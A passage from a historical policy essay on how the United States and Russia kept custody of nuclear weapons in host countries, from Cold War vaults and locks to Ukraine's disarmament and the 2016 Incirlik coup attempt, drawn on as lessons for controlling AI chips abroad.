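Anyone trying to seize a bomb has to get past the guards and the storage vault before the lock matters. During the Cold War, bombs for allied alert aircraft were either on the aircraft or in a separate storage area, and loading them from storage could take hours. In 1988 the United States authorised a new type of vault that largely removed the need to keep armed aircraft on the runway. The vault is built into the concrete floor of an aircraft shelter, holds up to four bombs under a hardened lid, and is surrounded by cameras and motion detectors. A small crew can raise a bomb and load it within minutes.

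Contractors built 215 of these vaults for the US Air Force at 13 sites in seven countries. They can hold 860 bombs, several times the number of bombs now in Europe. The vaults protect well against intruders on foot. Activists easily got through the outer perimeter of Volkel air base in the Netherlands in 2014, according to the National Security Archive, but that was only the first obstacle. The vaults are less reassuring against a host government, because at an allied base they lie under shelters for the host's own aircraft.

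The vaults also depend on the people who run them. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (Kristensen, 2005) uses declassified Air Force histories to show that some American custodial units at allied bases had become weak in the 1990s. Most of their commanders were new to command at that level, and staff were arriving untrained at the command posts that handled emergency messages. The Air Force added inspections in response, and scores improved somewhat in 1995. Until 1998, NATO had no procedure for checking whether American units in Europe were ready for their nuclear mission.

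If an enemy was about to overrun a site, the guards could destroy the weapons. By 1961 the military had drafted a manual for doing this with explosive charges, or by burning the weapons as a last resort. Later in the 1960s the Pentagon apparently required that troops be able to destroy every weapon at a site promptly on command. Stevens watched troops practise at bases across Europe and admired their efficiency, but he was later astonished at how much damage they would do if they ever destroyed the weapons en masse.

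The explosions could scatter plutonium across the host country. A 1960 Los Alamos study also found that, with certain designs, detonating one weapon's conventional explosives could affect neighboring weapons in ways that raised concern about a nuclear detonation. Engineers called this the "popcorn" problem. In 1964, when the Army became concerned about destroying many weapons at once, Sandia offered to develop a system that would stagger the explosions. The Army did not accept the offer, but Sandia continued the project as far as evaluating prototypes.

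Emergency destruction therefore made more sense against an advancing Soviet army than against an ally. An American officer facing a coup would have to decide, perhaps within minutes and without knowing who was winning, whether to set off explosions on the territory of a state that might still be friendly afterwards. Command disablement is much easier to order because it ruins the weapon without endangering people nearby. But the custodians have to act before they lose control of the site, and after a false alarm the United States is without the weapon until the plant can rebuild it.

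### Two decades of installation

Wiesner expected the 1962 programme to finish by August 1964. Sandia's part began quickly, and Stevens reports that the first kits for missiles were available about seven months after the money was. But in July 1964 the deputy secretary of defense was writing to Bundy about a "modified installation" of PALs on various weapons, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. Ten years later, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL. The Navy did not have a comparable control on its submarine-launched missiles until 1997, though no host state had custody of those.

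By Bellovin's account, half of the locks were still mechanical in 1981, though other accounts say this figure refers to weapons in Europe. The combination locks of 1962 were meant to be temporary, but many weapons still had mechanical locks nearly twenty years later. The delay probably reflected the military's priorities, since locks that limited wrong guesses had been available for years by then.

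### The Minuteman codes

The best-known example of reluctance to use a lock comes from the United States. In the 1960s the government extended coded controls to the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in underground silos on American soil. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, wanted to be able to fire them almost immediately. Blair told the National Park Service that crews could decode an order and launch within 60 seconds.

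Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate* (Jacobson, 2018). In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair alleged that SAC had installed the locks but set the code to eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. He said crews had to check before a launch that nobody had accidentally dialled in another digit. When Blair told Robert McNamara, who had insisted on the locks as defense secretary, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

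When the House Armed Services Committee later asked whether this was true, the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. In the technical manual in force in 1973, the code dials normally stand at eight zeros, and the launch checklist has a step for turning the enabling switch but none for entering a code. The checklist of March 1978 adds a step for entering an unlock code. According to SAC's official history for 1977, the reason for the change was that SAC was removing the enabling code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it in the launch order.

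The manuals do not quite prove that the zeros were the code. The equipment might have stored the real code internally while the dials were left at zero, in which case the Air Force's denial could be literally true. But the SAC history supports Blair's more important point that, until 1977, the code was in the same underground room as the people it was supposed to restrain, so they needed nothing from outside to enable the missiles. How well a lock works depends on how much its keepers want to use it, and SAC was more worried about being unable to fire than about an unauthorised launch.

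Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, adds a political motive. Senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. Bellovin credits Blair's complaints to Congress with finally getting real codes into use, and Blair did press the Air Force and publish an article on the danger in 1977. According to the SAC history, though, SAC began to use the lock because it wanted to save money by employing fewer launch officers. They would be on duty more often and would need to sleep during their shifts. With only one of the two officers awake, SAC needed another safeguard against an unauthorised launch.

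## The Jupiter missiles in 1962 and the Greek and Turkish weapons in 1974

The United States faced two crises involving its nuclear weapons in host states before it had put locks on all of those weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy worried that someone might launch the Jupiter missiles in Turkey or Italy without his permission. In July 1974 Greece and Turkey, which both hosted American nuclear weapons, came close to war over Cyprus. In both crises, Washington first sent orders to its own forces.

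### Who could fire a Jupiter

In October 1959 Turkey agreed to accept fifteen Jupiter missiles. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the arrangements cumbersome because Turkey was to own the missiles while the United States kept the warheads. Seydi's *Turkish-American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) says that NATO's supreme commander could launch the missiles only if the American and Turkish governments both consented.

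Some American officials had disliked the plan from the start. Henry Owen, of the State Department's planning staff, warned in early 1959 that Washington could not easily take the missiles back if an irresponsible government came to power in Turkey. He also feared that Turkey might start a general war by firing them "in haste or error". In 1961 Chester Bowles, the under secretary of state, asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to ensure that the Turks could not use the missiles without American cooperation. McNamara replied that the Pentagon was introducing "the best feasible methods of control". The National Security Archive (2019) thinks he was probably referring to the two-key system and similar measures already in use in Italy.

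The Jupiters almost certainly had no coded locks when the crisis began. Installation was due to start that month at the earliest, and, going by Stevens's account, the first kits for missiles were probably not ready before January 1963.

### Kennedy's order to the custodians

Launching a Jupiter missile required two keys, so a Turkish officer could not do it alone, but a Turkish and an American officer could do it together if both believed that war had begun. This was a real possibility in October 1962. If the United States had attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might have struck the Jupiters in return, and the crews might have fired back before anyone in Washington had decided whether to launch.

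On 22 October Kennedy pressed Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to send the crews new instructions. According to History News Network, Nitze eventually gave in and said "we'll do it again". Bundy joked that Nitze should send him the documents to show to "a doubting master". Nitze's reply suggests that the Pentagon thought its existing orders were sufficient.

Within an hour General Maxwell Taylor, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent NATO's commander an urgent message that nobody was to fire the Jupiters without specific authorisation from the president. If anyone tried to fire them during an attack on the sites, even a nuclear attack, the American custodians were to destroy or disable the weapons.

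The custodians would therefore have had to do by hand part of what a PAL does automatically. Wrecking the missiles was also cruder than locking them, because a locked missile can still be used once the code arrives. Kennedy was evidently willing to lose the Jupiters during a Soviet attack to avoid a launch he had not ordered.

The order required nothing from the host. The custodians were already beside the weapons and could disable them without using Turkish roads or airspace. But the message had to reach them, and at least one base in Europe had depended on ordinary telephone lines. The custodians also had to be alive, free to act and willing to obey. The order offered little protection against an American officer who had decided to turn his own key. No one is known to have attempted a launch, so it is impossible to say how well the order would have worked.

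### Taking the Jupiters out

Removing the missiles offered more lasting protection, but Washington could not do it in a few hours. On 26 October Raymond Hare, the American ambassador in Ankara, warned that the Turks would object. The year before, they had firmly rejected an American suggestion to drop the Jupiter project, and Hare expected them to demand a large quantity of other arms to replace the missiles.

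The United States removed the missiles anyway, as part of the settlement with Moscow. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, secretly told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave Turkey in "four or five months". The Italian missiles had to be removed too, to make the Turkish deal less conspicuous. According to the National Security Archive, removing the missiles was not easy, because both countries had seen them as symbols of an American commitment to defend them. McNamara misled the Turkish defence minister about the deal and presented the withdrawal as a favour, on the grounds that Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would replace dangerous and obsolete missiles.

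A withdrawal plan from March 1963, held by the National Security Archive (1963), nicknamed the operation "Pot Pie". The United States would take home the warheads, the re-entry vehicles that carried them and the guidance systems. The rest of each missile would be stored nearby for dismantling. The host country would have little reason to seize a rocket without a warhead or guidance system.

### Schlesinger's orders in July 1974

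Greece in 1974 was close to what Representative Chet Holifield had feared when he spoke of a "Colonel's Revolt". A group of colonels had seized power in 1967, and a harder-line officer, Brigadier General Dimitrios Ioannidis, had overthrown their leader in November 1973. On 15 July 1974 Ioannidis had the president of Cyprus deposed, and five days later Turkey invaded the island.

The fullest official account is *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO’s Southern Flank*, a chapter by the Pentagon's historians at the OSD Historical Office. When the Turkish troops landed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave the US European Command an order concerning aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. The government has deleted the words describing the action he ordered, but the surviving text refers to the aircraft and then says "and from surface-to-air missiles in Greece",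 so the likeliest reading is that he wanted nuclear weapons taken off both.

Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state and national security adviser, gave some support to this reading when he told the British foreign secretary that the nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey "had been secured". That could mean the Americans had moved bombs from aircraft into storage, removed essential parts or merely added guards. They had not flown all the weapons out, since a record at the National Security Archive shows Schlesinger discussing a year later how to get the weapons out of Turkey.

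The missiles in Greece were probably Nike Hercules. The Department of Defense history of custody describes one way to control these missiles without a code. At sites in the United States manned by state National Guard units, a federal detachment controlled access to a plug that armed the warhead. Custodians in Greece could have stood the missiles down by withholding a similar part, but the history describes this practice only at the sites in the United States.

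Taking weapons off aircraft and missiles also protected against the effects of an air raid, which a PAL could not do. The day before the invasion, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, had told the government's crisis committee that Turkish action might include pre-emptive strikes on Greek airfields. Such a strike could have hit an aircraft carrying an American bomb and scattered plutonium across the base.

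### What the hosts could obstruct

The committee met again on 20 July. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of Meeting of the Washington Special Actions Group*, a Pentagon official admitted that the government had no full plan for a war between Greece and Turkey, although the American units in both countries had up-to-date contingency plans of their own. Lieutenant General John Pauly, representing the Joint Chiefs, urged the group to think about how to recover American aircraft, including 18 F-4 fighters in Turkey. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, one of Kissinger's advisers, worried that a general pullback would send a signal to the Soviets. The released minutes do not mention nuclear weapons, though long passages remain secret.

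The American custodians could carry out Kennedy's 1962 order by themselves. Schlesinger's 1974 order probably also required the host's cooperation, because the custodians had to get weapons away from aircraft and launchers that host forces operated, and would have to cross the host's territory to move anything off the base. According to the OSD Historical Office, there were reports that the Turks were not cooperating fully with the American efforts. Greece had commandeered an American merchant ship towing ten barges of munitions, three of them meant for Turkey.

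Schlesinger responded by halting military aid to both countries. Kissinger was furious and insisted on unannounced "technical delays" instead, because he feared that shipments would never resume after a formal cutoff. The two men also disagreed about the Greek government, which Schlesinger considered irresponsible and increasingly desperate. He thought it might attack Turkey in Thrace, where the two countries share a land border.

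On 21 July they debated another step, but the published history also withholds what it was. According to the surviving lines, the United States would have to inform the Soviets, who "would regard this as quite a plum", and Schlesinger temporarily persuaded Kissinger. Withdrawing nuclear weapons would fit that description, but so would some other reductions in American forces. That afternoon Washington gave Greece and Turkey twelve hours to accept a ceasefire, and both accepted. The history omits what Washington threatened to do if they refused. The symbolic value of nuclear weapons to their hosts had made the Jupiters awkward to withdraw. If Washington threatened to remove the weapons from Greece and Turkey, it was using that value as leverage over them.

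### The story of a standoff

Bellovin wrote in lecture slides from 2004 that the army and air force of either Greece or Turkey "apparently" had a staredown over American nuclear weapons in 1974. He did not say which country or give a source. The claim that some weapons in one of the two countries still had no locks that year comes from the same slides, which do not identify those weapons either.

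If it happened, Greece seems the more likely place. According to the OSD Historical Office, the junta's bungled mobilisation on 20 July put officers who were not loyal to the junta in command of combat units. Two days later, officers of the Third Army Corps demanded the return of Constantine Karamanlis, a former prime minister, and he took office on 24 July. A draft report for NATO's assembly had already described suspicion and antagonism between factions of the Greek officer corps. However, none of this directly involves nuclear weapons, and a split between rival officers is not necessarily a split between the army and the air force.

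A similar story from 1960 is a reason to treat Bellovin's account with caution. After that year's military coup in Turkey, staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy told State Department officials that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander, had twice almost ordered all the weapons there evacuated. When Norstad saw a record of the conversation, he replied that his headquarters had only reviewed its routine evacuation plans to make sure they were current, and that he had not known of the review at the time. Norstad had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but the two versions already differed widely within months, and Bellovin was writing thirty years after the Cyprus war. Historians could follow up his account, but it is too weak to support an argument about locks.

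### Did 1974 show that locks were needed?

According to secondary accounts, Schlesinger found in 1974 that several kinds of battlefield nuclear weapon still lacked PALs, and the military took about two more years to fit them. The timing suggests that the Cyprus crisis contributed to this work, but that is an inference, because the released passages about his July orders do not mention locks.

The events of 1975 are a better argument for locks. Congress cut off military aid to Turkey in February, and in July Turkey suspended American operations at four major intelligence sites and a radio navigation facility, but left Incirlik air base open for NATO purposes. On 9 August Schlesinger discussed the nuclear weapons with President Gerald Ford and General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. To avoid a "nasty incident", Schlesinger proposed telling the Turkish government that there had been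 some "mistake" and then getting the weapons out.

Brown mentioned that a couple of Turks had "wandered into these areas", apparently the weapon storage sites, during the takeover of American facilities. Under the existing instructions, an American officer who could not communicate with the outside was allowed to decide for himself to start shooting. Brown wanted to remove that discretion except in "an obvious raid". He had good reason, since an officer who was cut off might otherwise have killed two lost Turkish soldiers and escalated a dispute over aid into fighting between allies.

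A lock can make guards less likely to start a battle by mistake, even if nobody tries to steal anything. An officer who trusts it can wait and find out what is happening, whereas without a lock he has to assume that a seized weapon may be used before he can recover it. This only works if the guards believe the lock will hold, and Schlesinger's preference for removing the weapons suggests that he did not want to depend on that.

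The events of 1974 were a weak test of whether removal works. The United States apparently got weapons off the most exposed aircraft and missiles, and no host is known to have used or kept one. But Greece and Turkey were still allies that wanted American aid, and neither is known to have tried to take a nuclear weapon. They did take other things from the United States. Greece unloaded the American munitions, and the closures in Turkey deprived the United States of more than 80 percent of the information it had gained from its sites there. The guards, the locks or fear of the American response may have kept the nuclear weapons safe. It may also be enough of an explanation that neither government had much use for a nuclear bomb in a war over Cyprus.

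AI chips would be much harder to remove, because a large data centre holds tens of thousands of them and inspectors could not unbolt them and fly them out while the host controlled the airport. The nearest equivalent to taking bombs off alert aircraft would be to shut the chips down at the first sign of trouble, before the host had clearly broken an agreement. If the alarm proved false, the owner would lose some days of computing and could switch the chips back on, whereas the Jupiter custodians would have been left with wrecked missiles. But an inspector shutting down chips by hand would have to act before the host's soldiers arrived, as the custodians would have had to in 1962.

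## Ukraine's inherited Soviet weapons, 1991 to 1996

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine became host to the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, but the codes and the authority to launch the long-range missiles stayed in Moscow. This is the nearest real case to a host government holding locked weapons against the wishes of whoever has the codes, although Ukraine inherited the weapons rather than seizing them. Russia, which controlled their release, was also the neighbour many Ukrainians feared most, whereas in nuclear sharing an ally controls release. In that respect Ukraine is closer than Greece or Turkey to the proposals for AI chips, under which the United States and China would each need a rival's approval.

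Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, gives the figures below. The SS-19s carried six warheads each and the SS-24s ten.

| Weapons in Ukraine | Number | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| SS-19 intercontinental missiles | 130 | 780 |
| SS-24 intercontinental missiles | 46 | 460 |
| Long-range bombers | 44 | About 600, on cruise missiles |
| Tactical (shorter-range) weapons | About 2,600 | About 2,600 |

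The figures in the first two rows are fairly certain, but counts of the cruise missiles vary from 588 to more than 1,000. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives a range of 2,650 to 4,200 for the tactical weapons.

### Soviet locks, and the weapons that may not have had them

*The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) describes in general terms the several sets of codes needed to fire a Soviet long-range missile. The president and the defence minister each sent half of a permission code, and equipment combined the halves with a third code from the chief of the general staff. The launch crews also had to receive further codes to unblock the missiles, and the system locked them out after three failed attempts to enter these. If a crew tried to launch without authority, the equipment automatically alerted a command post near Moscow, which could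 deactivate the missiles.

The Soviet leadership, unlike Strategic Air Command, cared more about preventing an unauthorised launch than about firing quickly. Blair (1992), in *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R*, judged the Soviet safeguards stricter than those of any other nuclear power, including the United States. But he thought their designers meant them to resist tampering for "only a finite length of time", after which someone could bypass almost any of them.

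According to secondary accounts, the United States offered the Soviet Union its lock technology in 1971, but the accounts differ on whether Moscow accepted. In one account, the Soviet Union later developed a similar system, which it could have done either by accepting the help or by declining it and copying the idea. De Andreis and Calogero describe the Soviet codes without mentioning American assistance.

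It is much less clear that the tactical weapons had comparable locks. De Andreis and Calogero cite a Russian source who wrote that old tactical warheads had unreliable mechanical devices or none at all. Budjeryn suggests in a later book that locks existed and were controlled by the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the Russian defence ministry responsible for nuclear warheads. Polina Sinovets doubts this in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a review of the book. She cites General Yevgeny Maslin, who ran the directorate from 1992 and said that Russia's nuclear forces were not fully equipped with PALs until 1993. This evidence is indirect, since Maslin was not responsible for the tactical forces in Ukraine. Sinovets adds that even if the locks existed, Russian officers could not be certain of it, which would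 explain their hurry to remove the weapons.

Moscow hurried to bring its tactical weapons back to Russia. The Soviet military had begun secretly withdrawing them from outlying regions in the late 1980s, and in December 1991 Ukraine agreed to send those on its territory to Russia by July 1992. President Leonid Kravchuk suspended the shipments in late February 1992 because, he said, he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads. According to Sinovets, Russian officials threatened that the remaining weapons might be destroyed where they stood. The shipments resumed in April and finished in early May. Some Ukrainians objected, but parts of the military in Ukraine still answered to Moscow, and one man who remembers the transfer told the broadcaster RFE/RL that officers followed their orders. Moscow therefore removed the weapons it was least sure of while it still had people in place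 to do so, rather than relying on locks.

### Custody passes to Ukraine

The long-range weapons stayed, and Ukraine gradually took over the people who looked after them. In April 1992 Kravchuk ordered his defence ministry to assume "administrative" control of the strategic forces, which meant paying the troops, deciding their promotions and requiring them to swear allegiance to Ukraine. Moscow kept operational control, the ability to order a launch. The former Soviet republics soon disagreed about what "administrative" and "operational" control meant, according to the historian Joseph Harahan, quoted in *Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine*.

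Budjeryn finds that the bomber crews and many missile units had taken the Ukrainian oath by mid-1992, and the guards at the four central warhead stores by mid-1993. The top missile commanders kept their Soviet oath until early 1994. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat in the negotiations, reports that Ukrainian officials told the Americans in autumn 1993 that practically everyone had sworn the oath in 1992 and that only Ukrainians ran the stores. Retired Russian officers later confirmed to Pifer that the warheads had been in sole Ukrainian custody. They had little reason to invent this, since it meant admitting that Russia had lost physical control of the warheads.

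The accounts differ mainly about dates and the most senior officers. By the second half of 1993 Ukrainians were almost certainly guarding the stored warheads, so Russia had lost the protection that American custodians gave the United States in Greece and Turkey. The Russian officers told Pifer they had trusted their Ukrainian counterparts to act responsibly, largely because they had served together in the Soviet missile forces, a bond that a foreign inspector at a data centre could not count on.

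Kravchuk also wanted to be able to stop Moscow from launching missiles from Ukraine. In April 1992 Yakov Aizenberg, whose company in Kharkiv designed missile guidance systems, told Ukraine's Defence Council that engineers could not add a "blocking button" without Russian consent. Ukraine had cruder ways to block a launch. Blair reported that Kravchuk could apparently cut communications at the missile army's headquarters in Vinnitsa, though Moscow could bypass the headquarters in an emergency. De Andreis and Calogero mention parking a truck on the roof of a missile silo.

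Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that no missile would leave Ukraine without Kravchuk's order. According to Budjeryn, Kravchuk's veto depended entirely on one general's loyalty and willingness to consult him after receiving a launch order. Her account is more persuasive, because the officials had an obvious interest in appearing to be in charge. Still, while control of the ground gave Ukraine no way to order a launch, it gave some chance of obstructing one, which was more than Italy had obtained over the American weapons on its soil.

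### Estimates of how long full control would take

Ukraine was unusually well placed to work on the locks. According to De Andreis and Calogero, it had built the SS-24s, and one of its factories had made the locking devices for Soviet ballistic missiles, although the design centre was in St Petersburg. War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, argues that Ukraine could have used this industrial capacity to take direct control of parts of the arsenal.

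The most specific estimate came from senior Russian officers who, according to Time magazine, believed that Ukraine was making an all-out effort to break the codes, especially those for the bombers' weapons. They calculated that it would need six months to a year, but the magazine did not explain how they reached that figure. The officers knew the system better than anyone in the West, but they also had a reason to alarm Western governments, which were pressing Ukraine to disarm. Their estimate is best treated as a rough guide to what Russia, as the releasing authority, feared.

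Breaking the codes would also not have given Ukraine a usable nuclear force. According to De Andreis and Calogero, it would still have had to build many other things almost from scratch, including warning radars, satellites, command posts and secure communications. It also lacked the satellite data needed to aim the missiles at new targets. The SS-24 could not hit anything closer than about 2,000 kilometres, which ruled out most of the Russian cities that Ukraine might have wanted to threaten. De Andreis and Calogero thought Ukraine could manage such an arsenal only in the longer term, but gave no estimate in months.

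Ukrainians familiar with the weapons had similar doubts. Volodymyr Tolubko, a retired missile general and one of the few people in Kyiv who openly argued for a nuclear deterrent, conceded that Ukraine could operate one only in close cooperation with Russia. Volodymyr Horbulin, later the president's national security adviser, recalled that the country had neither the time nor the money to make the arsenal independent. The estimate of six months to a year therefore covers only the lock, and a working deterrent would probably have taken years.

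Ukraine was probably not trying as hard as the Russian officers believed. Its foreign ministry told Western embassies in December 1992 that the government had deliberately refrained from seeking control over the explosive devices. That was a diplomatic statement, but later research supports it. Sinovets and Budjeryn searched Ukrainian and American archives and found deterrence thinking "conspicuously lacking" in Kyiv's deliberations. However, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Ukraine at first announced that it intended to obtain operational control. Russian military officials replied that interfering with the command system would be a direct military threat to Russia. Anyone in Kyiv who considered working on the codes had to weigh that threat as well as the technical difficulty.

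### Why Ukraine gave the weapons up

The locks mattered partly because they tied the weapons to Moscow. The diplomat Volodymyr Vasylenko, who helped draft Ukraine's 1990 declaration of sovereignty, argued that the technology and control systems would always link a Ukrainian nuclear force to Russia's, so keeping the weapons would make the country less independent. His argument applied to Ukraine because its main aim was independence from Russia. A government that simply wanted more military power might not have been persuaded.

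Maintenance tied Ukraine to Russia in the same way. *Inheriting the Bomb*, the Arms Control Association's review of Budjeryn's book, notes that the warheads needed regular work by Russian enterprises. Kravchuk worried that Ukraine could not keep them safe without Russian help. Ukraine had some leverage too, because Russia depended on a Ukrainian factory to service some of its own missiles. But replacing the Russian work would have been very expensive for a country with a collapsing economy and hyperinflation.

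Western governments also pressed Ukraine to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons, and made diplomatic recognition conditional on a commitment to do so. In February 1993 the Ukrainian foreign ministry warned the country's leaders that keeping the weapons would put Ukraine in violation of the non-proliferation regime. Ukraine also needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States had great influence.

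In November 1993 the Ukrainian parliament ratified an arms-reduction treaty but rejected the clause that obliged Ukraine to join the NPT, and asked for security guarantees and compensation. De Andreis and Calogero write that by then American officials had realised that withholding aid until Ukraine disarmed would not work, and had started to provide it first.

In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Russia would take the warheads and pay for their uranium with about $1 billion worth of fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. The United States would help finance the exchange. Blair (1993) had already identified the sale of this uranium as Ukraine's main economic incentive to disarm. Ukraine insisted on receiving the fuel at the same pace as it gave up the warheads, so neither side had to trust the other with much at once. By late 1994 Ukraine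 had shipped 360 warheads and received 100 tonnes of fuel.

The security promises were weaker. A monograph from the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute calls them "very limited", and they mostly repeated commitments the nuclear powers had already made elsewhere. Ukraine's leaders knew this but still wanted a formal document, which they got in Budapest in December 1994, when Ukraine joined the NPT. The last warheads left in the late spring of 1996. Russia broke its promises by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022, so a future host would have good reason to ask for more than assurances.

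Budjeryn attributes Ukraine's disarmament to several causes at once and thinks it would have taken longer without the NPT. Pifer believes that things could have gone quite differently if Kyiv had seriously expected a Russian invasion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation therefore goes too far when it reads Budjeryn's research as proof that keeping the weapons was never an option.

### How much the locks contributed

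Moscow held the launch codes for the strategic missiles in Belarus and Kazakhstan, as it did for those in Ukraine. Belarus had 81 single-warhead missiles and joined the NPT in July 1993 with little bargaining. Kazakhstan had 104 much larger missiles, asked for recognition as a temporary nuclear state, and joined in February 1994. Ukraine did not join until December 1994. The three states faced much the same central controls, so the controls cannot explain why Ukraine took longer. Politics explains it better, since Belarus was content to stay close to Russia and Ukraine was not. But all three disarmed, so the locks may still have made disarmament easier in each.

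Locking a weapon evidently does not remove a state's motive to bargain with it. Ukraine could not fire its missiles, but it exchanged them for reactor fuel, American aid and a great deal of diplomatic attention.

The agreement of January 1994 came twenty-five months after the Soviet breakup, and the last warheads left more than two years after that. If the Russian officers were right and Ukraine had started on the codes at once, it would have broken them by the end of 1992, before Washington had worked out an offer that Kyiv would accept. The locks could have covered at most about half of the time the negotiators needed. For the rest, the negotiators depended on Ukraine's reluctance to try, its fear of Russia's response and whatever else it lacked besides the codes. A host that wanted to use the weapons might have worked on the locks during the talks.

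## Incirlik air base during and after the coup attempt of 2016

On Friday 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Some of the plotters used Incirlik, a Turkish air force base in the south of the country where, by outside estimates, the United States stored about 50 nuclear bombs. According to the Turkish government, the general commanding the base was among the plotters. Chet Holifield had worried about a "Colonel's Revolt" in a host country more than fifty years earlier. The crisis around the American bombs began and ended within a weekend, whereas Ukraine had years to decide what to do with its weapons.

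### The night of 15 July

*Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Sisk, 2016) draws on what American personnel told the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. Hardly any of the events have a clock time, but their order is fairly clear.

When the coup began, American aircraft from Incirlik were flying over Turkey, Iraq and Syria as part of the bombing campaign against the militant group Islamic State. A Turkish tanker aircraft had just taken off from the base to refuel the F-16 fighters that would bomb the parliament in Ankara. Colonel David Trucksa, who commanded an American air group at Incirlik, learned of the coup when a subordinate told him to turn on the television. While he was considering what to do if someone attacked the base, the power went out, including in the control tower that was supposed to guide his aircraft home. The base switched to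 generators to get the tower working again. Sergeant Derrick Goode banged on doors to wake people, and by daybreak the base was on full alert. Officials at the Pentagon could not reach their usual contacts.

Turkish officials also said that crews from Incirlik had refuelled the plotters' jets. Some news reports alleged that F-16s involved in the coup had taken off from the base, but this claim has less support. WGBH (2016) described the evidence against Incirlik personnel as scarce.

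As the coup collapsed, General Bekir Ercan Van, the Turkish base commander, asked the Americans at Incirlik for asylum. They refused, reportedly telling him that the base was Turkish soil and that the United States could do nothing for him. Turkish police later arrested him. The Americans were also on Turkish soil, guarding a compound inside a base that belonged to Turkey.

### A week on generators

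On Saturday Turkey closed the airspace and sealed off the base for several hours, and the Pentagon confirmed that all operations had stopped. A spokesman for Erdogan's office said the government wanted to make sure nobody used the base for more attacks on civilians or public buildings, according to Reuters' *U.S. Resumes Anti-ISIS Airstrikes From Turkish Base* (2016). The closure was apparently aimed at Turkish plotters, but it also grounded American aircraft.

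The same day, the Turkish prime minister said that any country that stood by Fethullah Gulen would be at war with Turkey. The government blamed Gulen, a cleric living in Pennsylvania, for the coup attempt, but he denied involvement.

American flights resumed on Sunday 17 July, after what the Pentagon called close coordination with Turkey. By then Turkish officials had announced twelve arrests at the base, including Van's. Over the next few days Turkish police occasionally drove onto the base to arrest someone else. Goode said they never questioned Americans or searched American facilities.

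Outside power did not return until Friday 22 July. The Pentagon's press secretary had said the previous Sunday that base operations were unaffected, but an Air Force spokesman acknowledged water rationing and slightly fewer bombing missions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America’s nuclear weapons got tangled up*. Goode remembered no rationing. The spokesman's account seems more likely because he had little reason to invent a shortage, though the rationing may not have affected everyone. The roughly 3,000 American service members had orders to stay on the base.

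It is unclear why the outage lasted so long. According to The Guardian's *Turkey coup attempt raises fears over safety of US nuclear stockpile*, the government cut the power because it believed plotters had flown from the base. That would explain the first day or two, but the power stayed off for five days after Turkey let American flights resume. The government may have wanted to finish its arrests first, or to pressure Washington over Gulen.

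### Counting bombs that Washington does not acknowledge

American defence officials have never acknowledged that there are nuclear weapons at Incirlik, and they refused to answer questions about them after the coup attempt. The figure of 50 comes from Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists. News organisations repeated it widely, and Woolf cited it to Congress, attributing it to "unofficial reports". *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimates on government documents, media reports and commercial satellite images, checked in private conversations with officials when possible. Satellite images are good evidence of fences and shelters but cannot show how many bombs are in a closed vault.

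*Urgent*, Kristensen's 2019 article for the Federation of American Scientists, calls for the bombs' removal and gives the history of the stockpile. Incirlik held 90 bombs in 2000, 40 of them for Turkish F-16s. Those 40 had been at two other Turkish bases until 1996, when the US Air Force withdrew its custodial units from both. Around 2005, the US returned those 40 bombs to the United States, leaving 50 for American jets.

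The number of vaults is more certain. Kristensen (2015), in *Upgrades At US Nuclear Bases In Europe Acknowledge Security Risk*, used satellite images to identify a new double fence around 21 aircraft shelters with vaults in their floors. Each vault can hold four bombs, so the 21 could hold 84. A stockpile of 50 would mean two or three in each. Kristensen put the original number of vaults at 25. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe*, give 33. Both papers take the 21 vaults inside the new fence to be the ones in use.

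The fence is about 4,200 metres long and has lighting, cameras, intrusion sensors and a patrol road between its two lines. Its length fits the *Los Angeles Times*'s description of a zone a mile long and a quarter of a mile wide, which would have a perimeter of about 4,000 metres. Kristensen told the newspaper that roughly 130 people were there solely to defend the weapons. The bombs are nearly 12 feet long and hard to move without the right equipment.

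In 2008 an Air Force review found that most nuclear storage sites in Europe fell short of American security standards. Incirlik's new perimeter was still under construction in September 2015, ten months before the coup attempt. A Turkish company was building it under a contract with the Turkish defence ministry, so the Turkish government presumably knew how the American compound's outer defences worked.

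### Terrorists, plotters and the Turkish government

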